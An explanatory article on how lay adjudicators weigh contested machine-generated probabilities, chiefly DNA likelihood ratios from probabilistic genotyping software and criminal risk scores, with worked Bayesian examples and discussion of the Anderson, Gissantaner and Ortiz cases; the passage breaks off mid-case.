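# How Judges, Juries and Other Lay Adjudicators Weigh Contested Machine-Generated Probabilities

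## What machine-generated probabilities are and who has to weigh them

A machine-generated probability is a number that software computes to express how likely an event is, or how strongly evidence supports one account of the facts over another. Such numbers appear in criminal trials, bail and sentencing hearings, and decisions about whether to release an AI system. The people who must act on them are often lay adjudicators, who decide disputes without expertise in the method behind the evidence. Jurors, most judges, and many regulators and board members fit this description.

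In one such dispute, described by Circuit Judge Bove (2026) in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, Pennsylvania State Police searched a bedroom and found a gun in a bag that also held two loaded magazines and the ID of Hunter Anderson, who was in the room and on parole. The state laboratory found DNA from several people on the gun but could not say with scientific certainty whether any of it matched Anderson's. Police then sent the laboratory's data to a private company, Cybergenetics. Its program, TrueAllele, calculated that the mixture was 11.5 trillion times more likely if Anderson had contributed to it than if another Caucasian person had. The company's founder defended the method at a two-day hearing against two defence experts, and the trial judge ruled that a jury could hear the figure. Anderson then pleaded guilty, keeping the right to appeal that ruling, and in March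 2026 the appeals court upheld it.

So no juror ever weighed the 11.5 trillion figure, but judges may not have been the only people who had to. In *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025) include prosecutors deciding whether to charge and defence lawyers deciding whether to recommend a plea among the people who need to understand such figures.

Anderson's number was a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if a competing hypothesis is true. In DNA cases, a police laboratory or a company produces the ratio, and the defence usually contests it. A judge decides whether the jury may hear it, and the jury decides how much weight to give it.

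A risk score is a number or category, computed from a person's record, that is used to predict an event such as rearrest or missing a court date. Public agencies, foundations and companies build the scoring tools, and court staff usually fill in the record. The side that the score hurts may contest it, and in practice this is usually the defence. The judge has the score when deciding on bail or a sentence.

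The process for handling estimates of how likely an AI system is to cause harm is less settled. The developer's staff usually produce them, sometimes with outside evaluators, and the developer may include them in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Outside researchers, regulators or dissenting employees contest them. The decision may fall to executives, a board, a regulator or, after something has gone wrong, a court.

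### From a mixed DNA sample to a likelihood ratio

DNA typing reached police forces in the mid to late 1980s. *Reference Guide on Human DNA Identification Evidence* (Kaye, 2025) recounts how courts first welcomed it and then fought over its statistics. The current dispute concerns tiny samples, often from more than one person, and the probabilistic genotyping programs that laboratories use to interpret them. These programs model a mixed or degraded DNA sample and report a likelihood ratio for whether a person contributed to it.

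Forensic laboratories look at a standard set of places on the chromosomes, called loci, where a short stretch of DNA repeats. The number of repeats varies from person to person. Each version of a locus is called an allele, and a person normally has two, one from each parent. The laboratory copies the loci, measures them and plots the result on a chart where each allele appears as a peak, which is taller when there is more DNA. One person can account for two peaks at a locus, so three or more suggest a mixture of DNA from different people.

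Several things then make the chart harder to read. An allele can fail to appear (drop-out), or a stray one can turn up (drop-in). The copying process produces small false peaks, called stutter, that are typically one repeat shorter than the true one. Two contributors may also share an allele, so that their peaks merge. *Probabilistic Genotyping Systems for Low-Quality and Mixture Forensic Samples*, a guide from the Federal Judicial Center, the education and research agency of the US federal courts, gives an example of a single profile that can be explained with or without the suspect's DNA.

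The analyst begins by entering the number of contributors and two competing propositions, usually that the suspect contributed and that an unknown person did instead. The program considers the sets of genotypes (each contributor's pair of alleles at a locus) that could lie behind the peaks. It gives each set a weight, which is the probability of seeing those peaks if that set were the true one. It also works out how probable the set is under each proposition, using how common the alleles are in a population. Gill, Benschop and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems*, write the ratio as

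LR = Σ Pr(O | S) Pr(S | H₁) ÷ Σ Pr(O | S) Pr(S | H₂)

where O is the observed data, S runs over the possible genotype sets, and H₁ and H₂ are the two propositions. The weight Pr(O | S) is the same above and below the line. Only the probability of the genotype set changes.

Suppose an invented locus has four peaks, at 12, 14, 15 and 17 repeats, the first two tall and the last two short. Assume two unrelated contributors, no drop-out, and a population frequency of 0.1 for each allele. One person's two alleles should give peaks of about equal height, so one contributor is almost certainly 12,14 and the other 15,17. The suspect is 15,17. If the suspect contributed, the other contributor is a stranger of type 12,14, which has probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02. If the suspect did not, both contributors are strangers, one of each type in either order, which has probability 2 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0008.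 The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.02 / 0.0008 = 25.

A program that ignored the peak heights would have to allow all three ways of pairing the four alleles, which would triple the lower figure and cut the ratio to about 8. The programs reach astronomical numbers by treating the loci as independent and multiplying their ratios. Nine loci like this one, with peak heights taken into account, would give a ratio of nearly four trillion.

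Real samples rarely allow such clean weights, and the programs differ mainly in how they assign weights. Gill and colleagues sort the models into three families. Binary models give a genotype set a weight of 1 if it is possible and 0 if it is not. Semi-continuous models allow for drop-out and drop-in but do not model peak heights directly. Continuous models use the heights in full. TrueAllele and STRmix, which the Federal Judicial Center lists as the two most common systems in the United States, find their weights with a simulation technique called Markov chain Monte Carlo. The program picks a genotype set and physical conditions, such as how much DNA each person left and how far it has degraded, and predicts the resulting peaks. It compares the prediction with the real chart, tends to keep choices that fit, changes something and repeats the process many thousands of times. The genotype sets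 it stays on for the most rounds get the most weight. Two other programs in regular casework, EuroForMix and DNAStatistX, instead search for the conditions that make the observed peaks most probable.

A ratio above 1 supports the first proposition, a ratio below 1 supports its rival, and a ratio of 1 supports neither. Even a careful reader can trip here. Bove wrote that a "positive" likelihood ratio supports the presence of the target's DNA, but a ratio of 0.001 is positive too, and it points strongly the other way. (The remark would hold for the ratio's logarithm, which some laboratories report.)

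### From past cases to a risk score

Risk scores often take very little computing. The developer collects records of people whom courts released in the past and what they went on to do. A statistical model finds which facts in those records were associated with the outcome being predicted, such as age, earlier convictions and missed court dates, and gives each fact points based on the strength of that association. For a new defendant, the tool adds up the points and looks up what happened to earlier people with the same total.

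If 300 of 1,000 earlier defendants with five points missed a court date, a new defendant with five points gets a risk estimate of 30%. Many tools show a category instead of the percentage, and someone has to choose the cutoffs. A county could label defendants with five points "high risk" even though 70% of them missed no court date. The category often determines a recommendation, and a judge's decision to depart from that recommendation is called an override.

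A judge therefore has to use a risk score and a DNA ratio differently. The risk score is already a probability that the defendant will miss a court date, and it reflects how often defendants in general do so. A judge who raises it because the defendant has a long record may be counting that record twice. The DNA ratio does not include a starting probability, so whoever uses it has to supply one.

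AI risk estimates, like risk scores, are probabilities of an event, but developers have no large record of past catastrophes from which to calculate them. They rely on tests of the system, expert judgement and chains of assumptions about how likely someone is to attempt a given harm, how much the system would help and how often the safeguards would fail. Much of the estimate is judgement, even when software does the final multiplication.

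### Prior odds, posterior odds and a common mistake

The starting point that a DNA ratio lacks is the prior odds, the odds on a hypothesis before the evidence is taken into account. The odds afterwards are the posterior odds. Bayes' theorem connects them:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a thousand other people are each as likely as the suspect to have left the DNA on an object, so the prior odds on the suspect are 1 to 1,000. If the laboratory reports a likelihood ratio of 10,000, the posterior odds are 10,000 ÷ 1,000, or 10 to 1, which is a probability of 10/11, about 91%. Counting the expected matches gives the same answer. For a clean sample from one person, a likelihood ratio of 10,000 corresponds to a random match probability of 1 in 10,000, the chance that a person picked at random from the population would match. Among the thousand others, the expected number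 of chance matches is therefore 0.1, compared with one certain match for the suspect.

The prosecutor's fallacy is to ignore the prior and read the probability of the evidence given innocence as the probability of innocence given the evidence. Someone who made this mistake here would treat the ratio of 10,000 as odds of 10,000 to 1 that the DNA is the suspect's, and would put the chance that it came from somebody else at about 1 in 10,000 instead of about 1 in 11. Both figures concern only whose DNA it is, and the Federal Judicial Center's guide warns that the ratio is not a probability of guilt or innocence.

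How much the mistake matters depends on the size of the likelihood ratio. Gill and colleagues point out that prior odds of 1 to X need a ratio of X to become even. A ratio of 11.5 trillion is enough to overcome almost any prior odds. Even if everyone on Earth were an equally plausible contributor to the mixture on the gun, the posterior odds that Anderson contributed would be more than 1,400 to 1. Bove, quoting another appeals court, said that on the DNA alone it would be unusual if Anderson had contributed nothing. That is a claim about the hypothesis, which a ratio can't support without a prior, but with a ratio this large the conclusion still holds. With a ratio of 10,000 and prior odds of 1 to 100,000, the same claim would be false, since the posterior odds would be 10 to 1 against. In a case like Anderson's, the main question is whether the 11.5 trillion figure is reliable, given that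 laboratories and software make errors.

Researchers mainly measure how much weight a juror gave the evidence by applying Bayes' rule in reverse. They divide the juror's stated odds after hearing the evidence by the odds stated before, which gives the effective likelihood ratio. A juror who moves from a probability of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 has gone from odds of 1 to 999 to odds of 1 to 99, an effective ratio of about 10. If the expert reported a ratio of 10,000, the juror's effective ratio is a thousandth of that. A juror who commits the prosecutor's fallacy gives the evidence too much weight, moving from prior odds of 1 to 1,000 to odds of 10,000 to 1, an effective ratio of ten million.

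Calculating an effective ratio requires a prior, which people find hard to state, and some researchers supply one. Morrison and colleagues note that Taroni and Aitken, in a 1998 study, told participants to start from a probability of 0.6. When one group gives the prior and another gives the posterior, the ratio describes the groups, not any individual juror. An effective ratio also doesn't show why someone gave the evidence that weight.

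### Too little weight, too much, or sensible doubt

The disagreement about lay adjudicators is largely over why they weigh these numbers as they do. One view is that people give the numbers too little weight. Morrison and colleagues quote an earlier review by Eldridge, which concluded that jurors "often undervalue evidence", particularly in disciplines that they already regard as less discriminating. On this view, people update their beliefs in modest steps, and nobody instinctively makes as large a shift as a ratio of a million requires.

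The opposite worry is that jurors will defer too readily to the evidence. Kaye suggests that a minority of American courts may have feared jurors would find DNA evidence conclusive, and so required proof that the laboratory had properly applied an accepted method in the particular case. Sallavaci, in *Algorithms on Trial*, reports a stronger charge from critics of genotyping software, that a likelihood ratio seems to answer the question before the jury and so usurps the jury's function and undermines the presumption of innocence. Sallavaci replies that the critics misunderstand both the evidence and the presumption. That may well be right about what a ratio means, but whether jurors nonetheless treat it as the answer is a question for experiments, not legal argument.

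The remaining view is that people do discount the numbers, and rightly, because they doubt the source. Someone who suspects that one laboratory report in a thousand contains a serious mistake has no reason to multiply the odds by a trillion. Morrison and colleagues suggest something similar to explain why participants in one experiment gave a ratio more weight when it came from DNA than from shoe prints. Participants may have believed there was a limit to how good shoe-print comparison could be. Morrison and colleagues concede that this explanation is incomplete, because the apparent limit did not show up when participants received random match probabilities.

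A low effective likelihood ratio can reflect either sensible doubt or underweighting, so researchers cannot tell the two apart from the size of the discount. They have to change the reasons for doubt, for instance by disclosing a method's false-positive rate (how often it supports a false hypothesis), and see whether the weight people give the probability changes by about the right amount. If people simply defer to the machine, that weight should hardly change, even after a cross-examiner has exposed a real flaw.

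## What the number covers and what it leaves out

Whether it makes sense to discount a machine-generated probability depends on what went into it. A lay adjudicator can first ask which hypotheses the number compares, and whether they concern the source of a trace, the activity that left it, or guilt. It also helps to know what people decided before the software ran, and which mistakes would have produced the same number.

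### Source, activity and offence

Forensic scientists sort hypotheses into levels. A source-level hypothesis might be that the DNA on a gun is the suspect's, an activity-level hypothesis that the suspect handled the gun, and an offence-level hypothesis that the suspect committed the crime. Specialists split the source level again, because mixture software can't determine whether DNA came from blood, saliva or skin. Anderson's ratio of 11.5 trillion concerned the source of the DNA, but the charge was that he unlawfully possessed the gun.

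People can leave DNA on things they have never touched. *Toward a European standard for elimination DNA databases* (Nogel, 2026) describes experiments in which DNA on the outside of evidence bags moved onto sterile swabs and fabric during routine handling. Anderson's gun was in a bag with his ID, so his DNA might have reached it from his belongings. Suppose, using invented figures, that people who handle a gun leave a profile like this one 60% of the time, and that a gun stored among someone's things picks up such a profile 10% of the time. The likelihood ratio for handling would then be 0.6 / 0.1 = 6, even if the source ratio were a thousand times larger. If a suspect agrees that the DNA is theirs, the source ratio adds nothing. Whether the suspect committed the offence is a further question, because a person can possess a gun in law without touching it.

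The ratio also depends on who the alternative contributor is assumed to be. Programs usually assume an unrelated person, and Anderson's ratio compared him with another Caucasian. *Assessing Adventitious Matches of Non-Donors Related to True Contributors* (2025) describes a test on simulated siblings, parents and children of people whose DNA was in a mixture. The software correctly excluded most of these relatives, but for every number of contributors tested, some of them got ratios of a million or more. If the defence is that the suspect's brother left the DNA, a ratio that assumes an unrelated person does not measure how strongly the evidence counts against that explanation.

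### Choices made before the program runs

An analyst estimates the number of contributors from the peaks, which is harder when drop-out hides a peak. Bove noted that TrueAllele's analysts also set parameters for degradation and decide how many times to run the program. Mark Perlin, the founder of Cybergenetics, wrote in a 2026 Forensic Magazine column, *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, that the company analysed the data from the gun as a four-person mixture and ran the program five times.

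Assuming a high number of contributors may not harm the estimate for a true contributor, but it may still raise the risk of falsely including an innocent relative. Perlin, Dormer and colleagues (2014) write in *TrueAllele Casework on Virginia DNA Mixture Evidence* that the assumed number has no major effect on the likelihood ratio as long as it is high enough. In the test on relatives, though, assuming more contributors than the chart appeared to show produced more false inclusions, particularly when there was little DNA.

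Thresholds can matter far more. Perlin and colleagues give the example of a locus with two tall peaks, at 7 and 14 repeats, and two peaks half as high, at 10 and 12. TrueAllele used the heights and assigned a 98% probability to the minor contributor having the pair 10,12. About 2.7% of the population has that pair, so the ratio at this locus was 37. A manual method that counted every peak above a low threshold but ignored the heights gave a ratio of 4. A stricter manual method required every peak to clear a second threshold. The two short peaks fell just below it, so the analyst had to drop the locus. Over the whole mixture, the three methods gave ratios of about 21 quadrillion, 11 million and 1 million from the same data.

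The reference population supplies the allele frequencies. In the Virginia cases, Cybergenetics calculated a ratio for each of three populations, and the study used the smallest. *Decreased accuracy of forensic DNA mixture analysis*, which covers 83 human groups, reports more false inclusions for groups with less genetic diversity. Even when the analyst used the correct reference group and knew two of the contributors to a three-person mixture, the false inclusion rate was at least 1 in 100,000 for 36 of the groups. The code contains other choices, such as a function in New York City's program FST that the laboratory had not disclosed.

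### How error limits the ratio

Even if all these choices are sound, the ratio accounts for coincidence but not for laboratory error. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken (2003), in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence*, describe a rape case in which Philadelphia's police laboratory accidentally switched the defendant's reference sample with the victim's, then wrongly reported that the defendant might have contributed to the evidence. In another case, a Tulsa jury convicted Timothy Durham of raping a child, despite eleven witnesses who placed him in another state. The laboratory had failed to separate the victim's DNA from the rapist's and mistook the mixture for one man's profile, which happened to match Durham's. Durham was sentenced to 3,000 years and left prison in 1997, after new tests excluded him.

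Thompson and colleagues work out how the chance of such mistakes changes the weight of a match. Their evidence is the laboratory's report of a match, which might be wrong. If the suspect is the source, assume that the laboratory is certain to report a match. If the suspect is not the source, a report can come about in two ways. The profiles may match by coincidence, with probability r, or they may differ, with probability 1 − r, and the laboratory may report a match anyway, with probability e. The likelihood ratio for the report is therefore

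1 ÷ [r + e(1 − r)]

For a clean sample from one person, r is the random match probability, which is 1 divided by the reported ratio. Because r is usually tiny, 1 − r is close to 1, which leaves a simpler approximation that also serves as a rough guide for mixtures:

usable ratio ≈ 1 ÷ (1/LR + e)

LR is the ratio the software reports, and e is the chance of a false match from any cause its calculation leaves out. The usable ratio can never exceed 1/e, however large LR is.

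| Reported ratio | Usable ratio if e is 1 in 1 million | Usable ratio if e is 1 in 20,000 | Usable ratio if e is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 999 | 952 | 500 |
| 1 million | 500,000 | 19,608 | 999 |
| 11.5 trillion | 1 million | 20,000 | 1,000 |

The middle column uses 0.005%, the false-positive rate that Bove quoted from the Virginia study. For Anderson's number, 1/LR is about 0.00000000000009 and e is 0.00005, so the first term hardly counts and the usable ratio is about 20,000. Prior odds of 1 to 1,000 then become 20 to 1, or about 95%. Without the error term, they would have become 11.5 billion to 1. A better program that reported a ratio a thousand times larger would leave the answer at 95%, whereas halving e would raise the odds to 40 to 1. (Very small estimates of AI risk have a similar limit, set by model error, the chance that the calculation is itself wrong.)

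The limit matters most when there is little other evidence. Thompson and colleagues give the example of a suspect whom police find by searching a database, with prior odds of 1 to 1,000 and a random match probability of one in a billion. If e is 1 in 10,000, the posterior odds are 10 to 1 in favour, but if e is 1 in 100, they are 10 to 1 against. With prior odds of 2 to 1, an e of 1 in 100 still gives posterior odds of 200 to 1 in favour. Anderson was in the room with a bag that held both the gun and his ID, so prior odds of 1 to 1,000 are probably much too low for him. Prior odds of 1 to 1 would give posterior odds of 20,000 to 1.

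The rate e also differs from the chance that a particular match is false. Thompson and colleagues use the term "false positive fallacy" for confusing the two, an error that resembles the prosecutor's fallacy. If a laboratory wrongly reports a match in 1% of comparisons between different profiles, and the prior odds that the suspect's profile matches are 1 to 1,000, there will be about ten false reports for every true one. A reported match then has about a 9% chance of being true, not the 99% that the fallacy would suggest.

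### What the Virginia study measured

The Virginia study used real mixtures that analysts could not easily interpret by hand. The state's forensic department sent data to Cybergenetics, which reported on 92 items of evidence from 72 criminal cases. TrueAllele found a match in 101 of 111 comparisons with people connected to the cases.

To estimate false positives, Perlin and colleagues generated 10,000 random genotypes from each of three populations and compared all of them with the 101 matching profiles. Of the 3.03 million comparisons, 133 gave a ratio above 1, or about 1 in 23,000, which is the source of the 0.005% figure. A validation study tests a method on samples whose true answer is known, but here the true answer was known only for the simulated people, because nobody could be certain who had contributed to the real mixtures. Perlin and colleagues inferred that the matches were genuine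 partly from the low false-positive rate.

The developers' reply to the calculation above is that false positives become much rarer as the ratio grows, and the study supports them. Of the 133 false positives, 100 had ratios below 10, and only one exceeded 1,000, at about 6,000. For a ratio in the trillions, then, 0.005% greatly overstates the chance of a coincidental match. But the study used simulated genotypes, not samples handled in a laboratory, so it provides no estimate of e. The 0.005% illustrates the arithmetic and does not measure the risk of laboratory error in Anderson's case.

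The Cybergenetics report stated that "only 1 in 146 trillion people would match as strongly" as Anderson. According to Brann (2023) in *United States v. Anderson*, Perlin described this at the hearing as the chance that someone whose DNA isn't on the gun would get a match statistic as strong as Anderson's. Nobody has tested 146 trillion people, so a rate like this has to be calculated, and *A Fast-Fourier-Transform-Based Dynamic Likelihood Ratio Framework for Controlling False Positives* (2026) shows how to do so for matches between single profiles. The calculation starts from the likelihood ratio that each possible genotype would get at a locus and the probability that a random person has that genotype. Combining the loci then gives the share of unrelated people who would reach a chosen total.

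The definition of the ratio limits this figure. TrueAllele calculates a person's ratio by dividing the probability it assigns to their genotype, given the mixture, by the genotype's frequency in the population. Across random people, these ratios average 1, apart from small corrections for shared ancestry. If more than 1 person in 11.5 trillion had a ratio of 11.5 trillion or higher, those people alone would push the average above 1. The rate therefore had to be 1 in 11.5 trillion or lower, whatever happened in the laboratory.

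Brann, the trial judge, recognised that the figure was not a general error rate for TrueAllele and relied on the Virginia study instead. Bove later repeated the figure as the expert's estimated error rate for the case.

Neither figure covers swapped or contaminated samples. If someone at the state laboratory had accidentally contaminated the gun sample with Anderson's reference DNA, Cybergenetics, which received only data files, would have seen his peaks in the mixture and could have calculated an equally high ratio and an equally low error rate. Running a different program on the same files would not reveal the mistake. In their motion, Anderson's lawyers did not challenge the state laboratory's handling of the DNA, and Bove found no basis in the record for suspecting an error there.

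### How often laboratories swap or contaminate samples

Kloosterman (2014), in *Framework for Registration, Classification and Evaluation of errors*, reports that the Netherlands Forensic Institute carried out 472,127 DNA analyses from 2008 to 2012. Staff logged 145 sample mix-ups and about 500 contaminations, 179 of them in crime samples. They caught most problems before issuing a report, but 21 wrong matches or exclusions reached the authorities, seven of them false matches. Thirteen of the 21 arose after the laboratory work, when staff evaluated or reported a correct result, so retesting the sample might not have caught them.

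Seven in 472,127 is about 1 in 67,000, not far from the 1 in 20,000 in the example, but it doesn't measure e. It includes only discovered mistakes, and Kloosterman expected a significant number to stay hidden. The formula also requires a different denominator, the number of comparisons with people who were not the source.

Proficiency tests, in which laboratories analyse samples prepared by an outside provider, avoid part of this problem because the expected answers are known. *Study of CTS DNA Proficiency Tests with Regard to DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Bille, Coble and colleagues, 2022) reviewed tests from 2018 to 2021. Laboratories that did not report using probabilistic genotyping made 6 false positives in 53,016 comparisons, and those that did made none in 21,600. A true rate of 1 in 7,200 would still produce no errors in 21,600 comparisons about 5% of the time, so the second result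 does not show that the rate is zero. Bille and colleagues traced wrong answers of all kinds to causes that included one apparent sample switch, one possible contamination and five forms that participants seem to have filled in incorrectly. They conclude that the software was not to blame and that these tests are a poor measure of a system's overall reliability. The evidence supports them on the software, but a false match harms a defendant just as much when its cause is clerical.

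Contamination is much more common than false matches. *Lessons from a study of DNA contaminations* (Basset and Castella, 2018) found 709 contaminations in Switzerland's national DNA database from 2011 to 2015, or about 11.5 for every 1,000 profiles laboratories sent to it. Where police or laboratories could give details, 86% of the contaminations came from police. Nogel reports a similar rate in Austria, with 347 contaminations in about 46,000 samples. Norwegian researchers who compared the DNA of 51 police officers with samples from about 3,500 cases found 16 contaminations that nobody had noticed.

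These studies do not justify putting 1% into the formula. Most of the contaminations involved an officer's or a laboratory worker's own DNA, which would not normally create a match to a suspect. Nogel points out that it can still affect a mixture by adding alleles, raising the apparent number of contributors and changing the ratio. The main danger is the transfer of a suspect's DNA from one sample to another. Basset and Castella learned of only two contaminations between stains, but most of their cases were found by comparison with staff profiles, which would not detect a suspect's DNA.

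The right value of e depends on how the laboratory handled the particular sample. Thompson and colleagues suggest that processing the evidence and the suspect's reference sample close together in time and place could raise the risk of error. Repeat testing can lower it. If two independent tests each go wrong one time in 100, both will go wrong one time in 10,000. But a retest can't undo contamination that happened before the laboratory divided the sample, and sometimes the first test uses up the sample. Kloosterman, Sjerps and Quak (2014), in *Error Rates in Forensic DNA Analysis*, recommend estimating the probability of an undetected error in each case, and reporting it separately from the match probability if the court asks or there are signs of a mistake. Someone who receives both figures still has to combine them, which the formula can do.

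### The same questions for a risk score

Anyone weighing a risk score first needs to know which event it predicts. Many tools said to predict crime use data on rearrest. Many crimes lead to no arrest, and police sometimes arrest innocent people. Suppose that 20 of every 100 people released in each of two neighbourhoods commit another offence, and that police arrest half of those offenders in one neighbourhood and a quarter in the other. The rearrest rates will be 10% and 5%, and a tool that uses location, or anything closely linked to it, could rate people in the first neighbourhood as twice as risky.

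The percentage is also a group frequency, so it doesn't distinguish this defendant from others with the same points. The group may be unrepresentative, because developers can observe behavior on release only for defendants whom a court released. If judges detained the defendants who worried them most, the records may understate the risk for someone a judge would be inclined to detain.

A tool's percentages may come from another county or an earlier decade. Suppose 20% of defendants missed a court date where the tool was built, but reminders have cut the rate to 10% in the county that now uses it. The overall odds of a missed date are then 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 4, or 4/9 as high. If the tool's points still separate higher-risk from lower-risk defendants as well as before, every defendant's odds should shrink by the same factor. A score that once meant a 30% risk, or odds of 3 to 7, now means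 about 16%. A judge who takes the old percentage at face value will think the risk is nearly twice as high as it is.

Clerical errors affect risk scores differently from DNA ratios. If one file in 100 contains somebody else's conviction, the average accuracy of a 30% estimate barely changes, whereas allowing for error can reduce a DNA ratio from trillions to 20,000. But for the defendant whose file is wrong, the error may decide the risk category and the recommendation. The defence can usually check for such an error by reading the record, which it can't usually do for a contaminated swab.

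## Deciding whether the number may be heard and what the challenger may inspect

Before an American jury can weigh a disputed likelihood ratio, a judge has to decide whether jurors may hear it. In federal courts the main test is Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which covers expert testimony. Since December 2023 its wording has required the side offering an expert to show that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, the principles and methods are reliable, and the opinion reliably applies them to the case.

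In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested factors a judge might consider in deciding whether a method is reliable: whether scientists can test it and have done so, whether it has gone through peer review, how often it errs, what standards govern its use, and whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it. Some states, including New York, still use the older *Frye* test, which is based only on general acceptance.

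Admitting the number does not settle whether it is right, and it gives jurors almost no guidance on how much weight the number deserves. Bove repeated an earlier ruling that reliability is a lower standard than correctness. If a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that a program works properly on mixtures like the one in the case, that is enough to satisfy the requirement of a reliable method. Now suppose a juror agrees, and also thinks a faulty program would report a huge ratio for one innocent person in 100. The chance of a false report is then 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004, and the error ceiling described earlier limits the usable ratio to about 250, even if the program printed a figure in the trillions.

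Rule 702 doesn't apply to federal bail and sentencing hearings, so judges there can consider a risk score that hasn't passed the rule's reliability test. In *Loomis*, Wisconsin's supreme court let sentencing judges consider a score whose formula the developer kept secret.

### Gissantaner and the ratio of 49 million

In September 2015, after a quarrel over parking, a neighbour called 911 and said that Daniel Gissantaner, a convicted felon, had a gun. Police found a pistol in a locked chest in Gissantaner's house. In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2019), Judge Janet Neff of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan wrote that the chest belonged to another resident, Cory Patton, also a convicted felon, who had the only key. Patton told police that he had taken the gun from Gissantaner, but also that he had never seen Gissantaner with it. Neff thought the case rested almost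 entirely on DNA swabbed from the gun.

Michigan's police laboratory concluded that the swab held DNA from three people. STRmix attributed 7% of the DNA to the smallest contributor, about 49 picograms (trillionths of a gram), or the amount in eight or nine cells. It calculated a likelihood ratio of 49 million in favor of Gissantaner being one of the three.

Neff heard two days of testimony in 2018, found it too unclear to rule on, and appointed Michael Coble and Dan Krane as the court's experts. Both considered STRmix reliable in general, but only Coble considered it reliable in this case. Neff excluded the number, partly because the laboratory's report on its own validation gave no likelihood ratios or false-positive rates for mixtures like this one.

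Sutton (2021) wrote the appeals court opinion in *United States v. Gissantaner* that reversed Neff. Neff had considered whether anyone other than the developers had tested STRmix adequately. Sutton wrote that the testing factor concerns whether a method can be tested, and that even serious deficiencies in the testing do not make it untestable. He also held that peer review does not require independent authors. More than 50 peer-reviewed articles had addressed STRmix, and people unconnected to its development had written at least two of the studies. Sutton also denied that the court's independent experts had really split, noting that one of them, Krane, was president of the firm that employed Gissantaner's own expert and had already worked on the case for the defence.

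Sutton's reading makes the testing factor very easy to satisfy, because scientists can test any program that outputs a number, even a bad one, on samples with known contributors. Screening then depends mostly on the error rate and on how the laboratory applied the method. For the error rate, Sutton cited a study in which STRmix correctly excluded 99.1% of 300,000 people known not to be in a mixture. That leaves about 2,700 false inclusions, most of them with low likelihood ratios.

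The police laboratory had tested mixtures in which the smallest contributor supplied as little as 3.2% of the DNA, and others with as little as 10 picograms. Sutton thought these tests were enough to show reliable application, and that Neff should have accepted the government's offer of more data before excluding the evidence. He is persuasive about the offer but less so about the tests, because knowing that a laboratory ran a test is not much use without the result, and the false-positive rates, which a juror would most need, were missing.

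Sutton also found it puzzling that Neff relied on STRmix for the 7% figure but doubted its results for a 7% contributor. But the two outputs need different amounts of information. A program might estimate fairly well that someone left very little DNA, yet do badly at working out that person's alleles because there was so little of it.

The reversal did not decide who had handled the gun. Sutton pointed out that the small quantity might even help Gissantaner, since eight or nine cells could have reached the gun through a handshake with the housemate or through objects they both touched.

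### Anderson and the five factors

Bove agreed with nearly all of Sutton's reasoning and applied it to TrueAllele. The government had presented 42 validation studies, eight of them peer-reviewed. The company's founder, who was also the government's expert, had helped write seven of those eight. Bove considered this a matter for cross-examination, because anonymous scientists had reviewed the papers. But reviewers normally judge a paper's methods and reasoning, and seldom rerun the software or read its code.

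For standards, Bove cited 2015 guidelines from the Scientific Working Group on DNA Analysis Methods, which is associated with the FBI, and a 2020 national standard for validating these programs. The working group's latest guidelines, SWGDAM (2025), took effect in April 2025. Anderson's experts also wanted the software held to engineering standards. Bove took no position on whether that was a good idea, and held only that the lack of such standards was no reason to exclude the evidence.

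The evidence that TrueAllele was generally accepted was that about 400 organisations and more than 250 criminal defence teams had used it, and that courts had ruled it admissible in 37 cases. Lawyers often cite a program's users and past rulings in this way. In a 2025 decision published by the New York State Courts, prosecutors relied on the number of laboratories and courts that had accepted STRmix. In a January brief, the State of New Jersey (2025) called STRmix the predominant program in the country. A laboratory's adoption of a program is some evidence that it works, because laboratories run their own validation first. Court rulings are weaker evidence, because later judges often rely on earlier rulings.

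Anderson's experts said that computer scientists and software engineers did not generally accept TrueAllele. Bove replied that the relevant community was forensic DNA identification, and doubted there would be any limit to the disciplines a court would have to consult if every science that uses software had to satisfy programmers. That worry is reasonable for spreadsheets but less convincing for a program whose whole output depends on code that runs a long simulation, because an error in the code is then an error in the method.

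The judges in these cases also had trouble stating the ratio. Bove used the misleading word "positive" and described the ratio as comparing the probability of a mixture that includes the target's DNA with the probability of the same mixture including a random person's. But whether the mixture includes the target's DNA is in dispute, so it belongs in the propositions, not the evidence.

Neff made a plainer mistake, writing that the DNA was 49 million times more likely to have come from Gissantaner and two strangers than from three strangers. That is the prosecutor's fallacy, although a footnote conceded that the wording was loose. Sutton quoted the correct version and called it less accessible. Before making this mistake, Neff had heard three days of testimony and appointed two experts, which is more help than most jurors get.

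Both appeals courts left the remaining doubts to cross-examination at trial, but Anderson had pleaded guilty and would not have one. Most federal convictions come from guilty pleas, so the hearing before the judge may be the only time anyone questions the expert under oath.

### Ortiz, Johnston and Russell

In January 2020, San Diego police stopped a car carrying Francisco Ortiz and three other people, and found a handgun. The police laboratory's analyst, Adam Dutra, decided that a swab from the gun held DNA from five people. STRmix then gave a likelihood ratio of 542 million for Ortiz. The laboratory had validated the program for at most five contributors, and its policy was to treat six-person samples as unsuitable. Criminal Legal News, an outlet critical of secret algorithms, suggested that this limit might have influenced Dutra's count.

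Curiel (2024) excluded the ratio in *United States v. Ortiz*. Ortiz did not dispute that STRmix was reliable for up to five people, but argued, with Krane's help, that this sample probably contained DNA from six.

Twelve real peaks at a locus require at least six people. Krane counted twelve at several loci. Dutra thought two of them were artefacts, one stutter and the other "pull-up", in which one dye's signal leaks into another's channel. But the other passengers included a mother and daughter, who must share at least one allele at every locus. If both had left DNA on the gun, even Dutra's ten peaks would represent at least eleven alleles, which requires at least six people. Nobody had told Dutra about the mother and daughter. The sample was also small, and each run used about 15% of it, so only about 70% of the original DNA was left for the third run, on which Dutra based the count.

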